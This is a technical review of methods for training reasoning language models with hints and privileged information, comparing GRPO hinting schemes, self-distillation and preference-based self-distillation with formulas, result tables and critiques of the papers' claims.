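Hints can also help a model find responses worth reinforcing, while a verifier still scores them. In the usual setup, the model makes several attempts at a question, called rollouts, and the verifier gives each one a 1 or a 0. GRPO reinforces only above-average rollouts, so if they all fail, the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question 5% of the time will fail all of eight rollouts 66% of the time. A hint can turn some of these failures into successes.

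The hint here changes only which responses the model writes. If the correct answer is 400 but the hint gives 500, responses that end in 500 get a reward of 0 and any that reach 400 get a reward of 1. At worst, every response fails and the computation is wasted. With the same hint, hint-based labelling would make 500 the chosen answer.

But a verifier that checks only final answers still rewards invalid steps that end in 400, so many of these methods limit how much the hints reveal. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) turns human-written solutions into hints that suggest a way to think about the problem without giving the solution path. Similarly, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, reject hints that contain all or part of a solution in favour of "meta-hints", which offer only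 an abstract strategy.

Wang and colleagues argue that solution text often pulls the model too far from what it would write itself, which makes training unstable. Their method, HINT, first lets the model try alone, then chooses the training objective based on the outcome. It also scores how compatible the guidance is with the model's own behaviour, which it calls affinity, and gives less weight to updates with a low score.

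*HIPO* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to HIPPO, avoids this mismatch by taking hints from the model's own successful attempts. When some, but fewer than half, of the attempts at a question succeed, the method cuts off a successful one after 5% to 45% of its length and has the model continue from there. The new attempts replace groups from which the model could learn nothing. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics competitions by 5 points compared with plain GRPO.

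The model must eventually work without hints, so *Mitigating Distribution Sharpening in Math RLVR* (Xie, Lin and Yang, 2026) gradually shortens them during training. The hints are the opening parts of solutions by a larger model, which first sees some of the smaller model's responses so that it can write in a similar style. As the smaller model's accuracy improves, it sees less of each solution, and throughout training it attempts some questions with no hint. Without hints, 39.7% of the training questions stayed unsolved for the whole run, compared with under 5% of the questions that received hints.

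The gains on unaided tests were much smaller. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved from 11.4% to 13.2% on the 2024 AIME competition problems, and by 1.6 points on those from 2025 and 2026. So making nearly every question solvable during training doesn't mean the model will solve many more of them without help.

### Learning to Hint and the value of a hint once removed

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes HiLL, a system that trains a second model to write hints for the reasoner, the main model being trained. The hints should still benefit the reasoner after they are removed. HiLL acts only when all eight of the reasoner's attempts at a question fail. The hint writer then sees the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and proposes four hints. The reasoner tries the question eight times with each hint, and the attempts with the best hint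 replace the failed ones. HiLL penalizes hints that reveal the answer or important intermediate results.

HiLL scores a hint partly by its hint reliance, which for a response y is log A(y)/U(y), the reward implied by hint-based labels. Hint-based labelling trains the model towards responses with a high ratio, whereas HiLL treats a high ratio among right responses as a sign that they were right because of the hint. For example, Xia and colleagues prefer a hint that suggests factoring an expression to one that supplies the factors.

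If p_h is the share of hinted attempts that are right, and ρ̂ is the average reliance per token of the right ones, the hint's reward is

$$R = \big[1 - p_h^8 - (1-p_h)^8\big]\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\rho,\,0)}{0.3}\right)$$

The first factor is the probability that eight attempts include both right and wrong ones, since GRPO needs both to learn. It is zero for a hint that never works or always works, so an answer hint that made every attempt succeed would get no reward even if it avoided the penalty. The second factor lowers the reward as reliance rises. A hint that works in one attempt out of eight has a first factor of 0.66, and one that works in three has 0.98. The weaker hint still gets the higher reward if its reliance is lower by more than 0.12 per token.

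Xia and colleagues justify the penalty with an identity. Let p be the probability of a right response without the hint, p_h the probability with it, and ρ_c the average total reliance of the right hinted responses. Then

$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ \ge\ p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the hint changes the mix of right responses. The earlier method hint, which raised accuracy on the counting question from 40% to 60% without changing the wording, has a reliance of log 1.5, or 0.41. The answer hint in the table of sound and unsound derivations has 2.08. Of that, 0.92 comes from the higher accuracy and 1.16 from the shift towards unsound reasoning. Reliance therefore picks up a change that no check of the final answer would notice.

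The inequality is weaker support than it may seem. It describes one model at one moment, so it doesn't prove that training with the hint will improve the model's performance without it. It does imply that if the success rate with hints rises while total reliance stays low, the success rate without them can't stay near zero. But HiLL limits reliance per token, not total reliance. At 0.05 per token, a response of 400 tokens has a total reliance of 20, and the guaranteed minimum success rate without the hint is below one in a hundred million.

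The evidence for the penalty is therefore mainly experimental. These are average accuracies without hints:

| | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| **GRPO, no hints** | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| **Scaf-GRPO, hints from an outside model** | 21.5 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
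| **SAGE, hints the model writes itself** | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| **HiLL without the reliance penalty** | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| **HiLL** | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

The penalty adds between 0.8 and 1.8 points, and HiLL has the best average in every column. In Xia and colleagues' results, Scaf-GRPO at best matches GRPO, although they write that both earlier hint methods improve on it. Each HiLL training step takes 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step, so some of HiLL's lead over GRPO may come from the extra computation.

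The penalty made hints shorter and less mathematical, but not always more conceptual. One problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The answer is exactly 25. Xia and colleagues present HiLL's hint as high-level guidance, but it describes the angle as "yielding a result just above 25", which nearly gives away the answer and is slightly wrong. One attempt in eight still succeeded with the hint. The verifier rejected the other seven, whereas hint-based labelling could have made any of them the chosen response.

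HiLL keeps the hint in the prompt when it trains the reasoner, so the model is trained on responses it would write with the hint. However, the update does not directly make those responses more likely without the hint. STaR and hint-based labelling train on the plain question instead, but they use text the model might never have written by itself.

### Written reasons for existing labels

Some preference data sets include a written reason for each label. This reason is also called a rationale, but it explains a choice between two responses instead of solving the question. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) extends DPO to learn from these rationales as well as the labels. For a pair of responses to the counting question, the rationale might be that the rejected response left out the odd multiples of 5.

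A model can also see the answer when it writes rationales for training a judge. In *RationalRewards* (2026), which trains a judge for generated images, a larger model receives the human preference as a "hint" and writes a justification for it. The judge then learns to produce the justification and the preference without the hint. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) adapts STaR's loop to judges, which reason about two responses and then choose one.

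A model can rationalize a preference as easily as an answer, so these justifications may be as invented as the derivation that removes the multiples of 10 twice. But the preference existed before the justification, so a poor justification doesn't change which response the data set marks as better.

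## Privileged information in training: preference pairs and distribution matching

Hint-based labelling uses extra information to decide which of two texts a model should prefer. The earliest method for learning from such information used it only to estimate how hard each training example was, not to change the labels.

### Grading difficulty and softening targets

Vapnik and Vashist introduced learning using privileged information in 2009. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a program that has to tell from a biopsy image whether tissue is cancerous. In training, each image comes with an oncologist's report, but in use the program gets only the image.

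The method extends the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, and the classifier gives it a score f(x). Ideally y·f(x) would be at least 1 for every example. Real data rarely allow this, so each example gets a slack ξ, the amount by which it may fall short. The extended version, SVM+, calculates the slack from the privileged information x*:

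$$y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i = f^*(x_i^*)$$

If a report describes the tissue as inflamed and hard to read, f* can give that image a large slack, and the classifier no longer adjusts its boundary to fit the image. With known slacks, the error can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples can then reach an error that would otherwise take a million. This helps only if f* is much simpler than the boundary, since otherwise the slacks are as hard to learn as the classification.

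Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed a more general method, generalized distillation, which has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the labels from the privileged information, here the reports.
2. Record the teacher's probability for each class on every training example, softened by a temperature so that fewer are close to 0 or 1.
3. Train the student on the images, partly to predict the true labels and partly to match the teacher's probabilities.

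For an ambiguous biopsy, the student might see a soft target of 60% probability of cancer alongside the true label. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that the student will learn faster from soft targets because they contain more information than labels. A weight in the loss sets how much the soft targets count, so a developer with a poor teacher can rely on the true labels instead.

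Context distillation, which served as a comparison in the RLCD experiments, applies the idea to a language model's prompt. Askell and colleagues used it in 2021 to build a long prompt of example conversations into a model's weights. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Snell and colleagues (2022) a version in which the model generates answers with the context and then trains to imitate them.

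Bad privileged information is much more harmful when training has no separate label. A misleading report can slow learning in SVM+, but it can't change a sample's label from cancerous to healthy, because the label comes from elsewhere. Context distillation has no separate label, so a misleading prompt directly affects what the model learns. The same is true of hint-based preference pairs.

### On-policy self-distillation

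Context distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. In use, the student has to continue its own text, mistakes included, and it may never have practised recovering from them. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by having the student write and the teacher only score. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use it for mathematics problems with worked solutions:

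1. The student answers the problem without seeing the solution.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the initial model, gets the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. It computes a probability for every possible next token at each position of the student's response.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.

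With c for the worked solution, π₀ for the initial model and π_θ for the student, the loss for a response y is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<n})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

Suppose the student has removed the even numbers in the counting question and has 500 left. It continues with "So", which leads to the wrong answer of 500, with probability 0.6, and with "Next", which leads to the multiples of 5, with probability 0.4. The teacher's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at this position is 0.55. The training step corrects the student at the word where the error would begin, raising the score of "Next" and lowering that of "So", each in proportion to the 0.5 gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities.

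A variant that needs less compute uses only the tokens the student generated, and trains on the log-ratio of each token's probability under the teacher to its probability under the student. Before any training, the average of these log-ratios is Hint-δ with the sign reversed. G-Zero therefore already computes the signal that self-distillation would train the Generator on, but uses it only to reward the Proposer and filter the pairs.

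Distribution matching also copies side effects of the context. Zhao and colleagues found that a few stylistic tokens had much larger divergences than mathematical tokens and dominated training, so they capped how much any single vocabulary entry can contribute. Preference pairs don't allow this kind of control because each label applies to the whole response.

The worked solution can bias the teacher even when it is correct. A quicker way to solve the counting question is to notice that exactly four of every ten consecutive numbers end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which gives 400. If the reference solution uses inclusion-exclusion, the teacher may push the student away from this shortcut. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) explains that this happens because a single complete solution determines the target at every token. *OGLS-SD* (2026) points out that the best target for a student without the solution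 is an average over teachers with different solutions, which a few solutions can only approximate in practice.

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy at least comparable to GRPO's on three mathematics competitions, with far fewer generated tokens. But the improvement can fade with more training. In their review of this literature, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) note that the smallest model rose from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME25 by step 50 but finished at 41.1%.

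### π-Distill trains the teacher as well

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher must be able to use its context from the start. Penaloza and colleagues found that smaller models often can't do this. On Travel Planner, a test of planning trips with tools, some kinds of help initially lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the training tasks.

Their method, π-Distill, uses one set of weights for both roles and trains them together. The teacher attempts a task with the help in its prompt, and the environment gives a reward. One part of the objective trains the teacher to earn more reward without moving too far from the student. The other trains the student, without the help, on the same attempts:

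$$J = \alpha\, J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\, J_{\text{student}}$$

At α = 1, only the teacher trains directly, and the student improves through the shared weights. The setting closest to hint-based labelling is α = 0, where only the student trains directly, but it includes a reward that can be used to detect when the help has led to a failure.

The help came from successful attempts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1. Penaloza and colleagues removed its reasoning, since many companies hide this, and kept only its actions. The prompt contained either the full tool calls, the names of the tools, or a hint that the smaller model wrote after reading the attempt. These are the success rates for Qwen3-8B on Travel Planner and on two kinds of simulated customer service, of which only retail was in the training data:

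| | Travel Planner | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| **Reinforcement learning** | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| **Imitating attempts with full reasoning, then reinforcement learning** | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| **On-policy self-distillation with a reward** | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| **π-Distill, α = 0** | 40.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 |
| **π-Distill, α = 0.5** | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
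| **π-Distill, α = 1** | 44.1 | 29.7 | 9.3 |

The main result is that π-Distill, which had no access to the larger model's reasoning, beat the usual method, which did. With Qwen3-4B, the best version of π-Distill led by 7.4 points on Travel Planner and 2.0 on retail. The paper's text also reports a 6-point gain for π-Distill on airline tasks, but in the table that figure belongs to self-distillation. π-Distill's best gain on airline tasks is 4 points, measured on only 50 tasks.

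Penaloza and colleagues found that training only the student worked badly when the help lowered the teacher's score, whereas training the teacher too could turn the same help into an advantage. Hint-based labelling has no way to do this. They also found that divergence between teacher and student was consistently high on words that refer to the help, such as "hint". The phrase "as the hint suggests" poses the same problem in hint-based pairs. They added a penalty for such words, but it made little difference to the final scores.

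### Preference-Based Self-Distillation

*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (PBSD; Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the teacher that sees the worked solution but replaces distribution matching with a DPO loss on preference pairs. At each step, the current student writes the rejected response, and the initial model, with the solution in its prompt, writes the chosen one. The labels follow from how the responses were produced, without anyone comparing them.

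Let S(y) be the current student's probability for a response and A(y) the teacher's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{S(y_w)}{A(y_w)} - \log\frac{S(y_l)}{A(y_l)}\right], \qquad y_w \sim A,\quad y_l \sim S$$

Apart from length normalization, this loss differs from G-Zero's in two main ways. Its reference model is the teacher, which is given the solution, whereas G-Zero's reference model is never given the hint. It also uses newly generated rejected responses throughout training, while G-Zero generates all its pairs before a training round begins.

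Yu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 for 500 steps. "Math" is the average over AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25, three sets of competition problems, and "tools" is the share of correct tool calls on 94 test questions:

| | 8B, math | 8B, tools | 4B, math | 4B, tools | 1.7B, math | 1.7B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 61.5 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 45.7 | 37.3 | 36.9 |
| **Imitating the data set's solutions** | 59.4 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 51.1 | 36.4 | 39.7 |
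| **GRPO** | 63.8 | 68.8 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 37.5 | 42.9 |
| **Distribution matching** | 64.2 | 65.6 | 63.5 | 53.9 | 43.2 | 37.2 |
| **PBSD** | 65.2 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 44.7 |

PBSD has the highest score in every column. It leads distribution matching by 0.5 to 1.1 points in mathematics and by 6.4 to 7.5 points in tool use. The tool-use lead is more convincing, although 6.4 points is only six questions. PBSD's tool-use lead over GRPO is smaller, at one to three questions. With Qwen3-4B, PBSD also beat distribution matching on three coding tests and on IFEval, by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

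The lead in mathematics on the 4B model may be smaller than the table shows. Yu and colleagues say the main results come from step 500, but the AIME25 score of 69.0 matches the best checkpoint in another table, which lists 68.7 for step 500. In their comparison of β values, the default setting averages 63.7, only 0.2 above distribution matching.

### Does PBSD improve on its teacher?

Yu and colleagues claim that PBSD trains toward a model better than the teacher. They use the objective behind DPO, but with the teacher in place of the starting model. For a reward r, the best model under this objective multiplies the teacher's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. They prove that this model scores at least as well as the teacher on the objective, and strictly better if the teacher's responses differ in reward.

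The proof is correct, but it assumes that the labels carry information about r. PBSD's labels record only which prompt produced each response. The calculation that gave log A/U for hint-based pairs gives the reward log A(y)/S(y) for these labels. This reward shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, and it is zero for every response when the two are equal. Multiplying A by exp(0) gives A, so the supposedly better target is then the same as the teacher.

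The gradient gives the same result. For one pair it is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log S(y_w) - \nabla\log S(y_l)\big]$$

If S = A, both log-ratios in m are zero for any pair, so every pair has the same weight, σ(0) = 1/2. The chosen and rejected responses also come from the same distribution, so the two terms in brackets cancel on average and the expected gradient is zero, although individual pairs still update the student in random directions. The sampling temperature of 1.1 that Yu and colleagues use doesn't affect this, because it changes both distributions in the same way.

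The student also can't settle anywhere else, at least if training can adjust the probability of each response separately. Let w(y) = log S(y)/A(y), which is high for responses that the student writes too often compared with the teacher. For two responses i and j, the expected push in favour of i is proportional to

$$e^{w_j}\,\sigma\big(\beta(w_j - w_i)\big) - e^{w_i}\,\sigma\big(\beta(w_i - w_j)\big)$$

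This is positive whenever w_j is larger than w_i. The response the student most underuses always gains, and the one it most overuses always loses, until every w is the same and S equals A. Labels by construction alone can therefore make the student match the teacher but not surpass it, and distribution matching has the same endpoint.

This depends on sampling new rejected responses as the student trains. If they all came from the untrained model, the implied reward would stay at log A/U, and the ideal result would be A·(A/U)^{1/β}. The helpful hint raises the probability of answering 400 from 0.4 to 0.6. At PBSD's default β of 0.1, training on old rejected responses would ideally raise the student's probability to 0.9998, while training on new ones would raise it only to 0.6. If the hint were misleading, training on old responses would move the student just as far in the wrong direction.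 Using new responses therefore limits both the harm from a misleading hint and the benefit from a helpful one.

The sensitivity test for β fits this conclusion. If the training target were A·exp(r/β) for some fixed reward r, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.02 would raise the exponent on exp(r) from 2 to 50 and should change the model substantially. The mathematics average moved only from 63.1 to 64.1.

Accuracy can't show an improvement on the teacher either, because the teacher has the answer in its prompt. The teacher's most common answer was right on all 30 AIME25 problems. The untrained student got 19 right, the student trained by matching got 22, and the PBSD student got 25. On 11 hard problems from AIME24, the teacher got 131 of 132 attempts right and the untrained student got 16.

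### Other explanations for the gains

If both methods eventually produce the same policy, PBSD's advantage must come from how training gets there or from how far the student got in 500 steps. PBSD may work mainly because the student imitates the chosen responses. Yu and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.188 per token between a teacher with the solution and the student, measured on the student's responses. Over a response at the training limit of 1,024 tokens, that adds up to about 190. The published loss sums over tokens, so with β at 0.1 the margin m starts at about −19 or lower, and the weight σ(−m) is practically 1 for almost every pair.

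With a constant weight, the rejected responses contribute nothing on average, because the expected gradient of a model's log-probability over its own samples is zero. This is only roughly true at a sampling temperature of 1.1. Without their contribution, the method reduces to ordinary training on the teacher's text, which is context distillation. The experiments don't include training on PBSD's chosen responses alone, which would show whether the pairs add anything. Their imitation baseline instead uses the data set's own solutions, which another writer produced and which lowered mathematics scores at all three sizes.

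The large starting margin also weakens the paper's statistical argument. Yu and colleagues argue that pairs are most informative when m is near zero, and that a teacher made from the same model keeps m moderate. When m is −19, the factor they use to measure information is about 0.000000006, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

PBSD may also do better because training changes its student less. On the 11 hard problems, the average response lengths were 42,400 for the untrained student, 17,600 for the teacher, 19,000 after distribution matching and 28,300 after PBSD. (Some individual lengths exceed the stated limit of 38,912 tokens, so they may be in characters.) The student trained by matching writes almost as briefly as the teacher, which doesn't need to search for an answer it already has. The PBSD student's responses shortened less, and it may have kept more of its self-checking.

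Distribution matching with a lower learning rate, or for fewer steps, might then do as well as PBSD. Some evidence from the smallest model suggests otherwise. Robert and Qader list the best checkpoints that Zhao and colleagues found for this model, which average 43.4 in mathematics, below PBSD's 44.3.

The gains might also have little to do with the solutions. Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of context on Qwen3-4B:

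| Teacher's context | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worked solution and answer** | 77.3 | 69.0 | 45.6 | 64.0 |
| **Answer only** | 76.8 | 68.6 | 45.3 | 63.6 |
| **Possibly flawed reasoning and the right answer** | 76.9 | 68.8 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| **No training** | 74.5 | 66.1 | 42.0 | 60.9 |

They interpret this as robustness. But the answer alone produced nearly 90% of the gain, so the reasoning in the context can't have contributed much. A larger teacher, Qwen3-14B, did as well without any solution, averaging 63.6 compared with 63.7 for the teacher that had one. All three contexts in the table contained the right answer, so the test doesn't show what a wrong hint would do. It also has no control without a reference solution.

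The limit of 1,024 tokens may explain part of this. These models usually need many more tokens to solve hard competition problems, so many pairs probably consist of two openings that stop before any answer. The student could learn from them how to start a problem calmly and directly, whatever the context contained. A teacher can also help for reasons unrelated to its context. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) finds that a teacher in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, can improve the same model's responses in non-thinking mode without seeing a solution. Finally, every model in these experiments is a Qwen model, and Robert and Qader cite findings that even random training signals can raise Qwen's reasoning scores, but not Llama's.

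### Pairs compared with matching

Distribution matching gives far more signal per response than preference pairs do. For a response of 1,024 tokens and Qwen3's vocabulary of about 150,000, the teacher supplies over 150 million probabilities, while a preference pair supplies one label for two responses. If the rejected response counts the even numbers correctly and then omits the multiples of 5, training lowers the probability of the correct count along with that of the mistake.

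Much of the extra signal is of little use, though. In their review, Robert and Qader describe an analysis by Armandpour and colleagues in which only about half of the tokens pushed the student towards success, and matching helped mainly on responses that were going wrong. Kara and Ersoy found that a teacher with a reference solution tries to change tokens throughout the response, including correct ones. When they replaced the solution with a critique that kept the student's correct steps word for word, accuracy rose by 5.27 points. A pair has the advantage of including a complete response written by the teacher. Matching gives feedback only on the paths the student takes, so a student that never tries inclusion and exclusion gets no feedback on how to carry it out.

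PBSD was more stable than distribution matching in Yu and colleagues' experiments. On AIME25, matching peaked early and then declined, while PBSD's 8B model stayed between 71.0 and 71.8 from step 500 to step 1,000. Training on pairs probably isn't stable in general, because G-Zero also uses pairs and collapsed in its third round. PBSD's teacher never changes and always has a verified solution. Refreshing it from the student every five steps instead lowered the average from 64.0 to 63.4.

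Average accuracy can also rise while responses become less varied. Robert and Qader cite a self-distillation experiment in which Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Yu and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for PBSD.

Matching generates less text than PBSD or GRPO. For each problem at each step, it needs one response of up to 1,024 tokens, while PBSD needs two and GRPO needs eight of up to 16,000. But a matching step can still take longer. In one measurement that Robert and Qader cite, a matching step on Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2 seconds on an equal budget. An advantage of writing pairs in advance, as in G-Zero, is that a person can read them, or a filter can remove some, before training starts.

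Long contexts cause another problem for matching, because the teacher's prompt has to hold both the context and the student's whole response. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes a system whose context is feedback from a stronger model on an earlier attempt. The system shortens the student's maximum response in advance to leave room for this feedback. PBSD has the same limit because its reference model is also given the solution, but ordinary hint-based DPO does not.

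Both approaches depend on what the context contains, and the small differences in PBSD's context test may not carry over to other tasks. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* includes a task that requires arithmetic in base 9. When the teacher saw only the final result, both teacher and student did fewer than 4% of their calculations in base 9, and the student learned less than when the teacher saw a full solution. Qwen3 could already solve most of the competition problems, so the answer alone may have been enough to steer it towards methods it knew, but an answer can't steer a model towards a method it doesn't know.

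Comparing a good context with a bad one can remove some of the context's side effects. *RLCSD* (2026) describes a form of self-distillation that samples several attempts at a problem, then uses a correct attempt as the good context and an incorrect one as the bad context. Both go into the same prompt template, so the template's effects should largely cancel, as they do with matched instructions. But the method needs a verifier to identify which attempts are correct.

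## Does the hint make responses better? Tests with missing and wrong hints

Training with hints can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the hints' content. Repeating the training with the hints missing or wrong shows how much of the improvement depends on that content. Two 2026 studies of distribution matching included this control, but PBSD's context test did not.

### Training without the solution

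*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* uses AMPLE-MATH, its own collection of mathematics problems, each with six versions of the help. The versions end in the same answer and differ only in the reasoning they show. During training, the student, Qwen3-1.7B, answers each problem directly in at most 1,024 tokens. The teacher scores these responses in thinking mode, with one version of the help in its prompt. After training, the student takes the tests in thinking mode too.

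One control leaves the help out of the teacher's prompt. The student still has something to learn, because the teacher is in thinking mode and the student isn't. Another control gives the teacher the answer to a different problem. These are the gains over the untrained model on 384 held-out problems after 100 training steps:

| Teacher's context | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| **None** | 1.80 |
| **Answer to a different problem** | 1.67 |
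| **Right answer only** | 2.41 |
| **Central method** | 2.15 |
| **Key steps in order** | 2.80 |
| **Polished solution** | 3.10 |
| **Narrative summary** | 2.54 |
| **Complete reasoning** | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain remained without a hint, and using a wrong answer as the hint worked almost as well as giving no hint. On three sets of competition problems, both of these controls gained about 4.1 points on average after 50 steps, while using the complete reasoning as the hint gained 2.3.

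The polished solution added 1.30 points to what the student gained without help. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, from 0.20 to 2.41, excludes zero. But with six versions to compare, one can easily look good by chance, and the difference is not statistically significant after the Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons.

Most of the improvement probably comes from the thinking mode. The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. Training seems to have made an existing ability easier to use, which doesn't require showing the model a solution.

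The help made a clearer difference for another small model, SmolLM3-3B. At step 50, it scored 2.0 points higher with complete reasoning than without help. By step 100, it had fallen below its starting point with every context tested, though it fell least with complete reasoning. When the step-50 students answered directly instead of thinking first, the score with complete reasoning was 10.6 points lower than without help.

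*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* found similar results with three sizes of Qwen3. When the teacher used thinking mode and the student answered directly, training raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 56.2% if the teacher saw the full solution, and to 55.4% if it saw only the problem. When the student also wrote its training responses in thinking mode, training with the full solution lowered accuracy to 50.7%.

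### Short, long and unrelated contexts

The content of the context still matters somewhat. In single runs on AMPLE-MATH, replacing the polished solution with another problem's solution of the same length lowered accuracy by 1.95 points, and replacing the key steps in the same way lowered it by 2.15 points.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* compares the full solution with much shorter descriptions. For the counting question, the strategy might be "inclusion and exclusion", the framing "count the numbers that avoid two properties", and the category "number theory, integers in a range". The solutions averaged 657 tokens, and the three kinds of description 39, 25 and 18. The scores are averages over three competitions:

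| Teacher's context | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 35.93 | 60.28 | 62.13 |
| **Full solution** | 43.89 | 63.43 | 66.67 |
| **Strategy** | 40.83 | 64.07 | 68.24 |
| **Framing** | 42.78 | 64.81 | 66.85 |
| **Category** | 43.61 | 64.63 | 67.22 |
| **Answer only** | 42.13 | 63.61 | 66.76 |

The best short description beat the full solution by 1.39 points with the 4B model and 1.57 with the 8B model, while the full solution was best with the 1.7B model. Each score combines the best result from eight checkpoints on each competition, which favours lucky runs. But the framing and the category beat the full solution at 4B and 8B when averaged over three runs. They also did so under two scoring rules that don't select checkpoints.

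One interpretation is that a short hint leaves the teacher free to follow the student's approach, whereas a full solution ties it to one derivation. But the category works suspiciously well, since knowing that a problem is about integers in a range barely helps a model solve it. Here, too, the teacher was in thinking mode and the student wasn't, and the experiment has no run without a context. Much of the gain in every row might therefore have appeared without a hint.

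When the thinking modes matched, the hints ranked differently. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports averages over five models trained on responses of up to 256 tokens. The full solution raised accuracy by 0.9 points. The correct answer alone lowered it by 3.7 points, while a solution to an unrelated problem lowered it by only 0.7. Adding the complete reasoning to the solution lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 35.3 to 30.8.

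These results don't support a general rule about how much a hint should reveal. A short hint can reveal more than its writer intended. In an audit of 1,200 problems, *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* found that 1.4% of the strategies written by a very large model revealed something equivalent to the answer, even though the instructions forbade it. The share was 4.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote the strategies.

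### A measure of whether the teacher favours correct responses

Hint-δ measures how much a hint changes the probability of a response, but not whether the change is for the better. Where the answers are known, the AMPLE-MATH study measures this with what it calls correctness alignment. The model writes four unassisted responses to a problem, and the measure uses only problems with both right and wrong responses among the four. For each response y, let Δ(y) be the average change per token in log-probability from the student to the teacher. The correctness alignment of a problem x is then

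$$C(x) = \underset{y\ \text{right}}{\text{mean}}\ \Delta(y) \;-\; \underset{y\ \text{wrong}}{\text{mean}}\ \Delta(y)$$

If teacher and student differ only by the hint, Δ is Hint-δ with the sign reversed, which is the reward per token that hint-based labels imply. Suppose two derivations of the right answer, 400, have Δ values of −0.02 and −0.04, and two arguments for a wrong answer, 500, have −0.08 and −0.10. The hint makes all four less likely, but it lowers the right ones less, so C, the average Δ of the right responses minus that of the wrong ones, is −0.03 − (−0.09) = 0.06. C can be positive for one set of responses and negative for another even when both have the same average δ.

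The sign of C also depends on which model wrote the responses and how. With the complete reasoning as context, C was positive for Qwen3-1.7B's short direct responses and negative for its long responses in thinking mode. For all three contexts tested, training produced gains with the short responses but losses with the long ones. The two findings are consistent, but switching to long responses also changed how much of each response the training covered, so C may not be the cause of the losses.

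C can miss problems that matter for preference pairs because it scores only unassisted responses. The hint "The answer is 400" would get an excellent C because it makes every argument for 500 very unlikely. But the hint could still produce assisted responses with invalid steps that C never scores, because the model hardly ever writes them unaided.

### Equivalent controls for preference pairs

All these experiments test distribution matching, so the teacher writes nothing itself, which is probably why wrong answers did so little harm. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher was given correct answers, and to 40.8% and 42.2% with two kinds of wrong answers. But adding only an answer to the prompt didn't change the teacher's most likely next token at 98% of positions. Training also covered only the first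 1,024 tokens, which on hard problems often end before the student reaches an answer.

In hint-based labelling, the model sees the hint while writing the whole chosen response, so we can't assume wrong answers are harmless here just because they appear harmless in other settings.

To test hints for preference pairs, one would keep the rejected response unassisted and vary how the model writes the chosen one:

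| Chosen response | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| **Written with the question's own hint** | The full method |
| **Written with another question's hint of similar length** | The effect of having some hint in the prompt |
| **Written with a wrong hint for the same question** | The damage from bad advice |
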